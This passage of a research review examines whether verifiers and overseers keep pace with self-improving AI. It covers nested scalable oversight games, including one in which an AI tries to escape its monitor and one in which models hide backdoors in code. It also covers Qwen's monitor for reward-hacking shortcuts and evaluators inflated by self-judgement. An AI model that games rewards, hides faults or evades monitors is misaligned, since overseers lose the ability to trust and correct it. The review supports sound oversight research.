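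Only one of these experiments ran through successive generations of the same system. Song and colleagues took Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, had each one filter its own answers to GSM8K problems, trained it on the answers it accepted, and repeated the process with the new version. Accuracy rose at first, though for the two smaller models some of the rise came from learning to put answers in the required format. After two or three rounds, the gain from verification had fallen almost to zero, and it lasted no longer in larger models than in smaller ones.

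The acceptance formula allows two explanations for why filtering adds nothing. The verifier may accept correct and wrong answers at the same rate, or the model's answers to each question may have become all correct or all wrong, which leaves nothing to filter. The results lend some support to the second explanation. Over successive rounds, single answers became more accurate, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in many attempts fell. The models had apparently settled on wrong answers to some questions that they used to get right occasionally.

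This experiment is the most direct evidence on successive generations, and verification did not keep up in it. The models are old, and because no information entered from outside the loop, the result mainly concerns systems that rely entirely on their own judgement. The comparisons across model sizes are more encouraging, but each new size was pretrained afresh, which may not be possible in every round of a loop.

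### Tasks with and without cheap, decisive checks

How fast verifiers need to improve depends on the task. A proof checker doesn't need to improve, because it already rejects every invalid proof (a true-negative rate of 1). It may also reject some valid proofs, but as Stroebl and colleagues point out, the generator can keep trying until the checker accepts one. The danger Yu and colleagues found remains if developers use a less reliable verifier to decide which partial proofs the search pursues.

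Answers to web search questions take little effort to check, but the checks are not decisive. One BrowseComp question asks for a video game released in 1992 and gives clues about other games in the same series. Finding the game could mean looking through hundreds of pages, but someone who has a candidate can check it by looking up each clue. GLM-4.5 used an average of 75 tool calls to answer a BrowseComp question and 18 to check an answer.

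The difference was smaller on other benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, GLM-4.5 used 17 calls to solve a task and 11 to check it, and K2 used about 6 for each. On the search benchmark xbench-DeepSearch, checking was about as hard as solving, so Zeng and colleagues left the verifier out of their tests of extra compute. Checking had its largest advantage on the questions that took the most searching, which is promising for more capable systems. But many research questions lack the list of conditions that BrowseComp provides for checking an answer.

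Even a simple check is useful only if the verifier can carry it out. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A short computer program could check a solution perfectly, but they asked the models to check by reasoning instead. Only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles before filtering and 26% after, while smaller models in the same family gained essentially nothing. For tasks like this, developers can avoid the problem by writing a program to check the solutions.

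Some questions have no such check. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, accuracy rose from 14% for Qwen-2 1.5B to 41% for Qwen-2 72B, but filtering added less than one percentage point at any size. To tell whether an answer is right, a model has to know the fact, and if it knows the fact, it will usually have given the right answer already. Using a larger model from the same family therefore adds almost nothing to the gain from having the model check its own answers from memory. Access to a search engine would help more, because the model could look the answer up.

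## Using each generation to oversee the next

A fixed verifier catches a smaller share of errors as the generator gets stronger. One response is to keep the difference in strength small by having a trusted system check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger system passes, it becomes the trusted checker for the next, and so on up to systems that the first checker could not have judged directly. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight is any method by which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The nested version suits a self-improving loop, where each generation may be only a little stronger than the one before.

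### Where the proposal comes from

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on questions too hard for a person to judge. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer on its own. This makes it stronger, so the person can use copies of it on harder questions. The process can continue as long as the person and the copies together do at least slightly better than one copy.

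Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. In one task, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. The program split 32 repetitions into two sets of 16, which the model had already learned to handle. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. In the shuffle task, accuracy dropped slightly at each level of difficulty, because every answer relied on several answers from the level below. The experiments could not show whether people can split up real problems this way.

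*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person and the copies also inspect the model whenever training changes it, so they oversee the model as well as teach it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which is closer to a chain of evaluators because each agent helps a person judge the next one's work. A person training an agent to write novels, for instance, could use earlier agents to summarise the plot and check the grammar. The helpers' tasks must be narrower than the task they help judge, and judging the work must be easier than producing it. The helpers must also cover every aspect of the work, since training may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction.

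Leike and colleagues compare this to proof by induction. If the first agent is sound, and every sound agent produces a sound successor, then all the agents are sound. But if each step has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that 69 steps all hold is about 50%. Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors would grow from one agent to the next or whether training could dampen them.

Theorists have a partial answer for debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an output is correct and a person judges. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents rules for debate with worst-case guarantees, but only for "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those whose overall answer hardly changes when the answers to sub-questions are slightly wrong.

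### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

Both proposals from 2018 give a person a role at every step. Engels and colleagues study a simpler chain, in which one model oversees another without a person. They treat each step as a game that the overseer wins if it stops the other model from doing something harmful, such as inserting a hidden fault into a program.

They had 14 language models play in both roles and used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings, one as overseer and one as overseen. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseer's rating is *E*_G and the overseen model's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

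*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. A lead of 200 points gives it 76%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%.

Engels and colleagues then relate these task ratings to general ability. As a measure of general ability they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that the link has three parts:

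- Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game properly, and its task rating stays flat.
- Above that level, the task rating rises in a straight line. The slope is the number of task points gained per point of general ability.
- Once a model plays as well as the game allows, its task rating is flat again.

They found all three parts in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, though some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern well.

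Each oversight game therefore has two slopes, *m*_G for overseers and *m*_H for overseen models. Suppose that each new system is *s* general points stronger than its overseer. On the rising parts of the lines, the overseer's lead in task rating changes by

(*m*_G − *m*_H) · *s*

from one generation to the next. If the overseers' slope is steeper, the lead grows and each check is more reliable than the last. If the overseen models' slope is steeper, the lead shrinks, and any initial lead eventually disappears. The comparison of slopes therefore answers the question of whether oversight keeps pace.

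For example, suppose that each generation is 100 general points stronger than the last, *m*_G is 0.8, *m*_H is 1, and the overseer starts with a lead of 200 points. The first check succeeds 76% of the time. The lead falls by 20 points per generation, so the success rate is 50% after ten generations and 24% after twenty. If the two slopes were swapped, the success rate would be 91% after ten generations.

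The slopes are the kind of measurement needed for Gleave's argument about robustness and capability, but they are limited because none of the overseen models had trained against its overseer.

### Results from four games

In Mafia, players try to identify the one member of their group with a hidden hostile role. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer decides which answer is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseen model hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one. In Wargames, one model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

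The last column of the table gives the predicted success rate of a whole chain when the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer and developers choose the best number of steps.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's rating | Slopes favour | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | Overseer | 13.5% |
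| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | Overseen model | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | Overseer | 9.4% |

The slopes favoured the overseer in three of the four games, but the predicted success rates are low because they also depend on who is ahead at the start, while the slopes describe only how the contest changes. Wargames has favourable slopes but the lowest success rate, 9.4%. A chain may consist of a single step, so a single step in Wargames can succeed at most 9.4% of the time. By the Elo formula, the first overseer's rating must then be at least 390 points below the final system's.

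The figure for Debate is much higher than the others but hardly above chance, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The flat line for debaters is also partly due to the design of the game, because when debaters become more capable, the one arguing for the truth improves along with its opponent. The pattern held on three of the four question sets, which had only 20 questions each. On the fourth, both lines were mostly flat.

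In Backdoor Code, the overseers had the advantage among the models tested. Even the strongest overseen models did not clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest overseers. The overseen models' slope was steep because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect. The share of attempts that work cannot exceed 100%, so this source of improvement must run out. Unless stronger models also learn to hide faults better, the prediction of 10.0% may be too pessimistic.

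### How many steps to take

Engels and colleagues calculate the success rate of a chain by multiplying the success rates of its steps. Take the case in which both slopes are 1 and the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer. In a chain of *n* equal steps, each system is 400/*n* general points above its overseer. Let *D* be the final system's task rating minus the first overseer's. In every step, the overseen system's task rating then exceeds its overseer's by *D* − 400 + 400/*n*, so the whole chain succeeds with probability

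*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*D* − 400 + 400/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*)

| Steps | *D* = 400: each step | *D* = 400: whole chain | *D* = 0: each step | *D* = 0: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 44.3% | 0.03% | 88.8% | 30.6% |

When *D* is 400, an overseer and an overseen system of the same general ability have equal task ratings. Shorter steps raise the overseer's chance of winning each contest towards 50%, but never above it. This improvement is too small to make up for having to win more contests, so a single step is best.

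When *D* is 0, the task gives the overseer a 400-point lead over a system of equal general ability. A single step of 400 points removes that lead, so the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer leads by 200 at each step, so it passes each check 76% of the time and both checks 57.7% of the time. Shorter steps cannot raise the lead above 400 points, so each check still fails at least 9% of the time. Beyond two steps, the additional chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier checks.

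Smaller steps therefore help only when the task favours the overseer, and only up to a point. Engels and colleagues prove that when both slopes are 1 and the game heavily favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches the general gap times ln(10)/400, or about one step per 174 points. That is 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

High reliability requires a very large advantage. For a chain of ten steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.9% of the time, which takes a lead of about 1,200 points at every step. The predictions for the four games are far below that level.

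### Independence and lasting trust

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the success rates for chains by multiplying, which assumes that the steps are independent. This is doubtful because successive generations often share training data and developers, but dependence could raise or lower a chain's success rate. If the same circumstances caused both checks in a two-step chain to succeed or fail together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 57.7%. But a system that passes the first check may have a weakness that makes it worse at detecting the same weakness in its successor. If that lowered the second step's success rate from 76% to 60%, the chain would succeed 46% of the time, which is less than a single step achieves.

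*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that reviews that depend on one another can undermine oversight, and that a failure may persist across successors after an ineffective correction. It recommends testing whether oversight still works after each change to how the system improves itself.

Adding layers of review may also add no information. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves this for a stack of judges in which each sees only what the previous judge passes on. If the first judge leaves out a piece of evidence, no later judge can recover it. The proof applies to people who see only the final overseer's report, but not to overseers that examine the next system directly, as they are meant to in this chain, or that receive extra records such as the sources a model retrieved.

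The assumption that an approved system stays trustworthy is harder to defend. In the games, the overseer wins by detecting a fault or a hostile player, but to get a trustworthy system, developers still have to correct the system or build another, and the correction has to work. The Elo model omits this stage, as well as the possibility that a system behaves well while under examination and badly once it becomes the overseer. Engels and colleagues simulated deception by instructing models to deceive, and they note that models trained to behave adversarially over time would be a more realistic test. They also assumed that debaters would oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

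### Predictions beyond the tested models

The 14 models in the experiments had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. To predict success at a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed they would not level off, although their own three-part model implies that they eventually do. The predictions would be too optimistic if the overseers' line levelled off first, and too pessimistic if the overseen models' line did.

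Predictions for larger gaps are even less certain. The team's summary on a discussion forum, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, gives a success rate near zero for gaps beyond about 1,000 points. Debate is an exception in the paper, with a predicted success rate that settles at around 50%.

The models are also old. The team ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o. Newer models have had much more training on tasks with automatic scores, which could change either slope.

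### Tests of single steps in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with 2026 models or run a chain of oversight through several generations. Recent studies test single steps of the chain, including the first, in which a person oversees a model.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific developments, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people's answers were combined by weighted voting. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements. Debate helped, but even with voting the answer was wrong about a third of the time, which is a weak first step for a chain in which each generation oversees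 the next. Accuracy before the debate was low partly because of the study's design, in which about half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

Simpler methods have done worse. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The paper also reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed, and attributed part of that success to evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

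Carro and colleagues had mixed results with AI judges. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These results do not contradict the favourable slope in Debate, because Engels and colleagues measured whether more capable judges do better, whereas Carro and colleagues measured whether debate helps a given judge.

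*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain such mixed results. In its version of debate, one strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of it acts as critic, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, reducing the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. A single critique, with no further argument, gave almost all of the benefit.

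The three successful pairings were also the most capable, which is encouraging for a chain of increasingly strong systems. But there were only five pairings, and two of the successful ones worked on a harder set of problems than the rest, so it is uncertain whether capability caused their success. Before relying on a step in the chain, developers could test both conditions on problems with known answers.

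Raychev and colleagues fitted a different pair of slopes in their experiments with story writers and judges. With judges that gave only a verdict, doubling the writer's size was associated with a rise of 186 Elo points in the quality of its best stories, and doubling the judge's size with a rise of 145. With judges that reasoned first, both figures were 113. A larger judge therefore helped nearly as much as a larger writer. But the two effects add together rather than oppose each other, so the slopes do not show whether judges keep pace with writers, and the fit uses only 16 combinations of models.

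Results for lie detectors are more favourable. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied training in which a lie detector flags suspicious answers while people or models label the data. According to Canale, with a detector that catches 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the trained model grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The trend held for detectors that catch at least 80%. The comparison holds the detector's accuracy constant as the model grows, but in a chain of generations, developers would have to establish that accuracy again for each new system.

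## Evaluators that are updated during the loop

Developers can also revise the evaluator while the loop is running. The Qwen team favours this approach because it expects every fixed evaluator to fail eventually. When reward hacking appears, the developers change the evaluator so that the behaviour no longer earns a high reward, and training continues with the new version.

Updating an evaluator does not always make it more accurate. A stricter AI judge may reject more good work as well as more bad work, and a model that judges itself may come to score its own output highly whatever its quality. Whoever updates the evaluator therefore needs a way to check whether it has improved, which is the same problem that the evaluator was meant to solve for the system it scores.

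### Qwen's behaviour monitor

Software tests check only the finished code, so they cannot show whether a model repaired a fault itself or looked up the published repair. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that checked how a model called Qwen-Turbo worked during reinforcement learning. The monitor logged the model's commands, its network access and the files it opened or edited. It then compared this log with a list of patterns, such as a search for the pull request containing the original repair. If an attempt matched a high-risk pattern, the training algorithm reduced its reward, even if the code passed all the tests.

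The team kept extending the list during training by repeating four steps:

1. Train the model for a while with the current list.
2. Sample some of its recent attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or matched a pattern.
3. Have an AI reviewer read these attempts and look for shortcuts that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any shortcut that recurs, and resume training with the longer list.

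The sample needs to include attempts that passed without matching any pattern, since a successful new shortcut looks like honest work to the monitor.

The team compared Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The table gives averages over the three versions. The total pass rate is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
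|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Shortcut detected, whether or not the attempt passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The model trained without the monitor had a pass rate nearly 8 percentage points higher, so developers who looked only at the tests would have preferred it. But over 40% of its successes involved a shortcut that the monitor recognised.

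The 20-point rise in clean successes probably overstates how much the model's skill improved, because the unmonitored model may have been able to honestly repair some of the projects on which it took a shortcut. If it could have done so for half of them, its clean success rate would have been about 54.5%, and the real gain about 6 points.

A more serious problem is that "clean" means only that the monitor found nothing. Training penalised whatever matched the list, and the same monitor then counted the matches, so training rewarded the fall from 28.57% to 0.56% almost directly. A model that had stopped using shortcuts and one that had switched to unlisted shortcuts would produce the same figures. The review step makes the second possibility less likely, but the reviewer is an AI system that can examine only what the log records. It could not detect, for example, whether the model had reproduced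 a published repair from its pretraining data. Developers could check the result independently by running both models without network access, or by having people inspect a random sample of the clean successes.

The four steps also include no test of whether a new pattern makes the monitor more accurate. If the reviewer added a pattern that also matched legitimate research, such as reading a library's documentation, training would discourage that research and the monitor would report it as hacking.

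The Qwen team found that changing what an evaluator looks at can also help. In training on web design, AI judges that saw only the code and static screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write more and more of it. The team built another judge that clicks buttons and fills in forms on each page in a live browser, then scores recordings of what happens. Models trained against this judge kept their code at a stable length, because extra code didn't raise their scores unless it changed how the page behaved.

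### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tests each new evaluator on an anchor before adopting it. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine and, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of programs that edit themselves. Each entry in the archive contains agents that do a task and agents that evaluate the results, such as a writer and a reviewer of scientific papers. It also contains an agent that edits the code of all of them, including its own. The search runs as follows:

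1. Freeze one evaluator. It scores every candidate until the next checkpoint, and the period between two checkpoints is called an epoch.
2. Search as usual, by editing promising entries to make new ones and testing entries on more tasks. The edits also produce new evaluators, which become challengers.
3. At the checkpoint, compare the frozen evaluator with the challengers on the anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For the paper reviewers, the anchor is 100 papers that human reviewers had accepted or rejected.
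4. Replace the frozen evaluator only if a challenger scores higher. If they tie, the old evaluator stays.
5. After a replacement, erase every score that depended on the old evaluator, and start the next epoch.

The comparison in step 4 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. If an evaluator has been right on *S* anchor cases and wrong on *F*, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *F*. Roughly speaking, the evaluator's accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding this score. An evaluator that was right on 9 cases out of 10 scores about 0.64, so it would lose to one that was right on 80 out of 100, which scores about 0.73. The rule makes it harder for a challenger to win through a few lucky verdicts.

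Erasing the old scores in step 5 prevents the search from mixing two standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of 20 papers by one writer, and its stricter successor accepted 10 of 20 by a better writer. If the archive kept both records, the search would favour the worse writer. In a walk-through of an earlier version of the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe erasure as the step that mattered most. When they kept the old scores in a control run, a new evaluator hardly changed the archive's ranking.

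After erasure, the new evaluator may have to score old work again. The system limits this rescoring by spacing its checkpoints increasingly far apart, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations. Even if every checkpoint led to a complete rescoring, a run of 12,288 evaluations would need fewer than 25,000 rescorings, whereas replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could require about 75 million. The system also saves the old outputs so that the writers do not have to produce them again, and it rescores an entry only when the search returns to it.

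### What the anchor guarantees

Let *Q* be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate of *Q* is within η of the exact value. If the system always picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η

The new evaluator's exact score is at most η below its estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the old evaluator's estimate, which is at most η below the old evaluator's exact score. The new evaluator's exact score is therefore at most 2η below the old evaluator's exact score.

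If η is 3 points, for example, an incumbent with an exact score of 80% might have an estimate of 77%, while a challenger with an exact score of 74.5% might have an estimate of 77.5%. The challenger would then replace the incumbent despite being 5.5 points worse. In the worst case, such losses could recur at each replacement. More testing reduces η, and if the system tests every candidate on the whole anchor, η is zero and each replacement is a real improvement on the anchor. Each replacement must then gain at least one case, so an anchor of *N* equally weighted cases allows at most *N* replacements.

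The guarantee covers only verdicts on the anchor, not those on the candidates the search produces. An evaluator could become more accurate on the anchor while a new generation of writers learns to exploit a weakness that no anchor case tests.

### Results with co-evolving evaluators

The most prominent result comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks, with agents powered by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's own tests guided the search, and an evolving code reviewer supplied an additional score. The best agent from this search passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. At higher reasoning effort, the lead was one or two tasks.

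It is also unclear how much the reviewer contributed. Iacob and colleagues report that the system replaced the reviewer 11 times, but that every reviewer before the last accepted over 80% of the failing patches (proposed code changes) it saw. The winning coder appeared after only three replacements, when the reviewer was still approving almost everything. The search may have benefited in another way, since 83% of the accepted edits to the code changed parts that the coder and reviewer shared. An edit kept because it improved the reviewer could also have improved the coder.

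The results on scientific papers matter more for the general question, because no automatic test can determine whether a paper is good. Each writer produced 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones, and a panel of four AI reviewers judged them. The panel accepted 21.8% of the papers from a writer that had evolved against a fixed reviewer. It accepted 38.8% from a writer that had evolved with changing reviewers at about the same search cost, and 40.5% from the best writer in a run about five times as expensive.

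One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system itself. Excluding that reviewer, the average acceptance rate still rose from 25.7% to 43.7%, and each of the other three accepted more papers. The writers had therefore learned something that raised their acceptance rate with reviewers they had not trained against. Because no human expert read the papers, it is unclear whether the increase came from better science or more persuasive writing.

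The gains in writing mathematical proofs were smaller. A panel of AI graders gave the best co-evolved agent an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for an agent evolved against a fixed grader and 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Without the co-evolved grader on the panel, the scores were 4.03, 3.60 and 4.08. The margins of error are about 0.4 points, so the three systems can't be ranked with any confidence.

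Iacob and colleagues present their results as early evidence from short runs. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge news article about the project, also calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the approach can scale.

### Turning accepted outputs into harder tests

An anchor of human-written papers cannot show whether a reviewer is too lenient towards AI-written ones. In the search with a fixed evaluator, the best reviewer agreed with the human decisions on 88% of the held-out papers, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, depending on the writer.

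To correct this, the system reuses the outputs that fooled earlier evaluators. When a challenger replaces a reviewer, the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted go into an adversarial pool, and later reviewers gain points for rejecting them. A reviewer's score is then

½ × (share of good anchor papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of bad anchor papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of the pool rejected)

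A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.5, so neither strategy wins. In the experiment, the search selected a reviewer that accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29–31% of the AI-written ones. Its agreement with the human decisions was 80%, down from 84% before the change.

The pool has no trusted labels, so the system assumes that a paper should be rejected if an AI wrote it and an earlier reviewer accepted it. This is a useful approximation as long as AI writers produce poor papers, but if they start to produce good ones, it rewards reviewers for rejecting good work. Equal acceptance rates for human and AI papers wouldn't show that a reviewer is accurate unless the two groups were equally good, which nobody has established.

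The coding experiment illustrates the risk, because tests showed which patches were correct. Nearly nine in ten of the patches that the early code reviewers accepted had passed the tests. Unless the system removed the passing patches from the pool, it was mostly rewarding later reviewers for rejecting correct code. The final reviewer was much stricter with failing patches, accepting 21% of them, but it also accepted only 35% of passing patches. The pool would be expected to produce this behaviour, though it may not be the cause.

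The pool also weakens the guarantee. Its contents change with each replacement, so successive reviewers are scored on slightly different objectives, and the new reviewer's score may fall short by 2η plus the change in the objective.

### Updating an evaluator without an anchor

Some methods update the evaluator with no anchor. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model answers questions, scores its own answers and trains on the ones it prefers, so each generation is both a new optimiser and a new evaluator. This is attractive for tasks with no known answers, because a model that becomes a better judge could train a better successor.

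However, the standard may also drift. Iacob and colleagues cite findings that language models prefer their own writing even when it is worse, and especially when they can recognise it. These findings do not show whether a model's scores become less accurate as it trains on them.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this directly. (This is not the Zhou of *Variation in Verification*.) Qwen3 models answered GSM8K mathematics problems and judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones. In each round, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. To audit the verdicts, Zhou compared them with the known answers to a separate set of 1,319 problems. This comparison played no part in the training.

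After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts and not from the training method.

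Most of the change was in the answers rather than in the judge. The original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model wrote before training and 89% of those the model wrote afterwards. The later wrong answers tended to be shorter and neatly structured, with errors in the arithmetic. In this experiment, keeping the original judge frozen would have misled a developer almost as badly as letting it change along with the model.

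Judges from other developers also accepted more of the wrong answers. A Llama judge's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. The share accepted by all three of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges rose from 44% to 65%, averaged over three runs. Zhou then used the three judges' joint verdict as the training signal. The model learned to satisfy all three at once, and a larger Qwen judge not used in training accepted 85% of its wrong answers, up from 56%.

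Zhou's experiment is a reason for caution about the Red Queen results on papers. Agreement among four AI reviewers is better evidence than one reviewer's approval, but in that experiment the other judges also accepted wrong answers that one judge had encouraged. Only a comparison with trusted labels revealed the problem.

The effect can also occur without training. In a test on programming problems, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and chose the one it rated highest. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap between its own pass rate and the pass rate on hidden tests from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

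### When self-judgement fails, and a partial remedy

Zhou's main result comes from a setting made deliberately difficult by having the models answer without reasoning at length, which kept their accuracy low and left many wrong answers to make more convincing. When they could reason first, accuracy was about 84%, and the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy was only 9 points. Part of the reason for the smaller gap is that a model that is right 84% of the time cannot overstate its accuracy by more than 16 points. Self-judgement is therefore riskiest on problems that the model usually gets wrong. With Gemma as both writer and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation.

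Zhou found that the judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and reject doubtful answers, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou concludes that seeing a plausible answer had made the judge more likely to agree with it.

When a version of this check in which the judge never saw the model's answer was used as a training signal, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented reward hacking, but the model's accuracy at mathematics did not rise.

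The remedy also depends on the judge being able to solve the problems. Here the judge got 93% of them right when it worked them out, while the model it was judging got about 20% right because it could not reason at length. A system that judges its own work at the limit of its abilities does not have this advantage. When judges in the programming test wrote their own solutions first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose slightly for the smallest judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

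An evaluator can sometimes do without known answers if it can gather evidence. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises both how it works and how it checks the result during a single task. Its evaluator inspects the result with tools, for instance by opening a spreadsheet and reading the cells instead of only checking for the right headings. When the system proposes a new evaluator, a fixed AI reviewer compares the old and new versions' reports on the same candidates. The reviewer sees each pair of reports in both orders, and the system adopts the new version only if it wins both times.

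Updating the evaluator in this way raised the share of office tasks completed from 35.4% to 37.0%, and of banking tasks from 47.1% to 49.5%. These gains are about the size of the variation between runs. Inspection with tools added slightly more, 2.7 and 3.5 points. A different search method that used the benchmarks' own scores reached 42.6% and 56.4%, so the agent's judgement remained a poor substitute for known results. The procedure runs for only three rounds before starting afresh on the next task, which leaves little time for errors to build up. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen over many generations.

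### Scores from different evaluators are not comparable

Once the evaluator changes, a score no longer has a fixed meaning. In one control experiment with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the writer ended with all 75 of its test papers accepted when the reviewer was fixed, but with about 90% accepted when the system could replace the reviewer. The perfect score mainly shows that the fixed reviewer could no longer tell one paper from another, not that the writer was better. That reviewer agreed with only 78% of the human decisions in the anchor, compared with 91% for the reviewer in the other run.

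For the same reason, Iacob and colleagues can name an overall winner only among agents, such as reviewers and coders, that have an anchor. For writers, they can name only the best of each epoch. To compare writers from different epochs, they had to give all the papers to one fixed panel after the search ended.

The problem applies to Qwen's monitor too. Adding patterns to the list can only increase the number of shortcuts found in the same attempts, so the share of clean successes might fall during training because the list has grown. Developers need to keep the full logs as well as the scores if they want to apply one version of the list to both an early model and a late one. Even then, using the latest list may favour the latest model, which has had the most training against it.

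### What the anchor leaves out

The anchors in the Red Queen experiments each contained roughly 100 cases for choosing evaluators. Using the same cases repeatedly makes the results less statistically reliable, and a set of this size covers only some of the ways in which work can be bad. The cases were also collected before the search began, so they could not include failures that first appeared in later generations.

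Performance on an anchor can differ greatly from performance in the loop. The code reviewers' anchor scores rose at each of the first three replacements, yet the reviewers still approved nearly every patch that the search produced. The final reviewer had the highest anchor score, and some of its improvement did carry over to the loop. On 337 patches that it and earlier reviewers had both judged, its balanced accuracy was 64%, against 52% for the earlier reviewers. Selection on the anchor therefore eventually improved the evaluator, but only modestly and well after the best coder had appeared.

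Errors in the anchor can make the system worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that automatically rewrote their own prompts for tasks such as legal compliance review. In one case, a single corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules, because deleting them made its output agree with the label. This is one practitioner's account, but the mechanism is simple, since a search that treats the anchor as always correct will also fit the anchor's mistakes.

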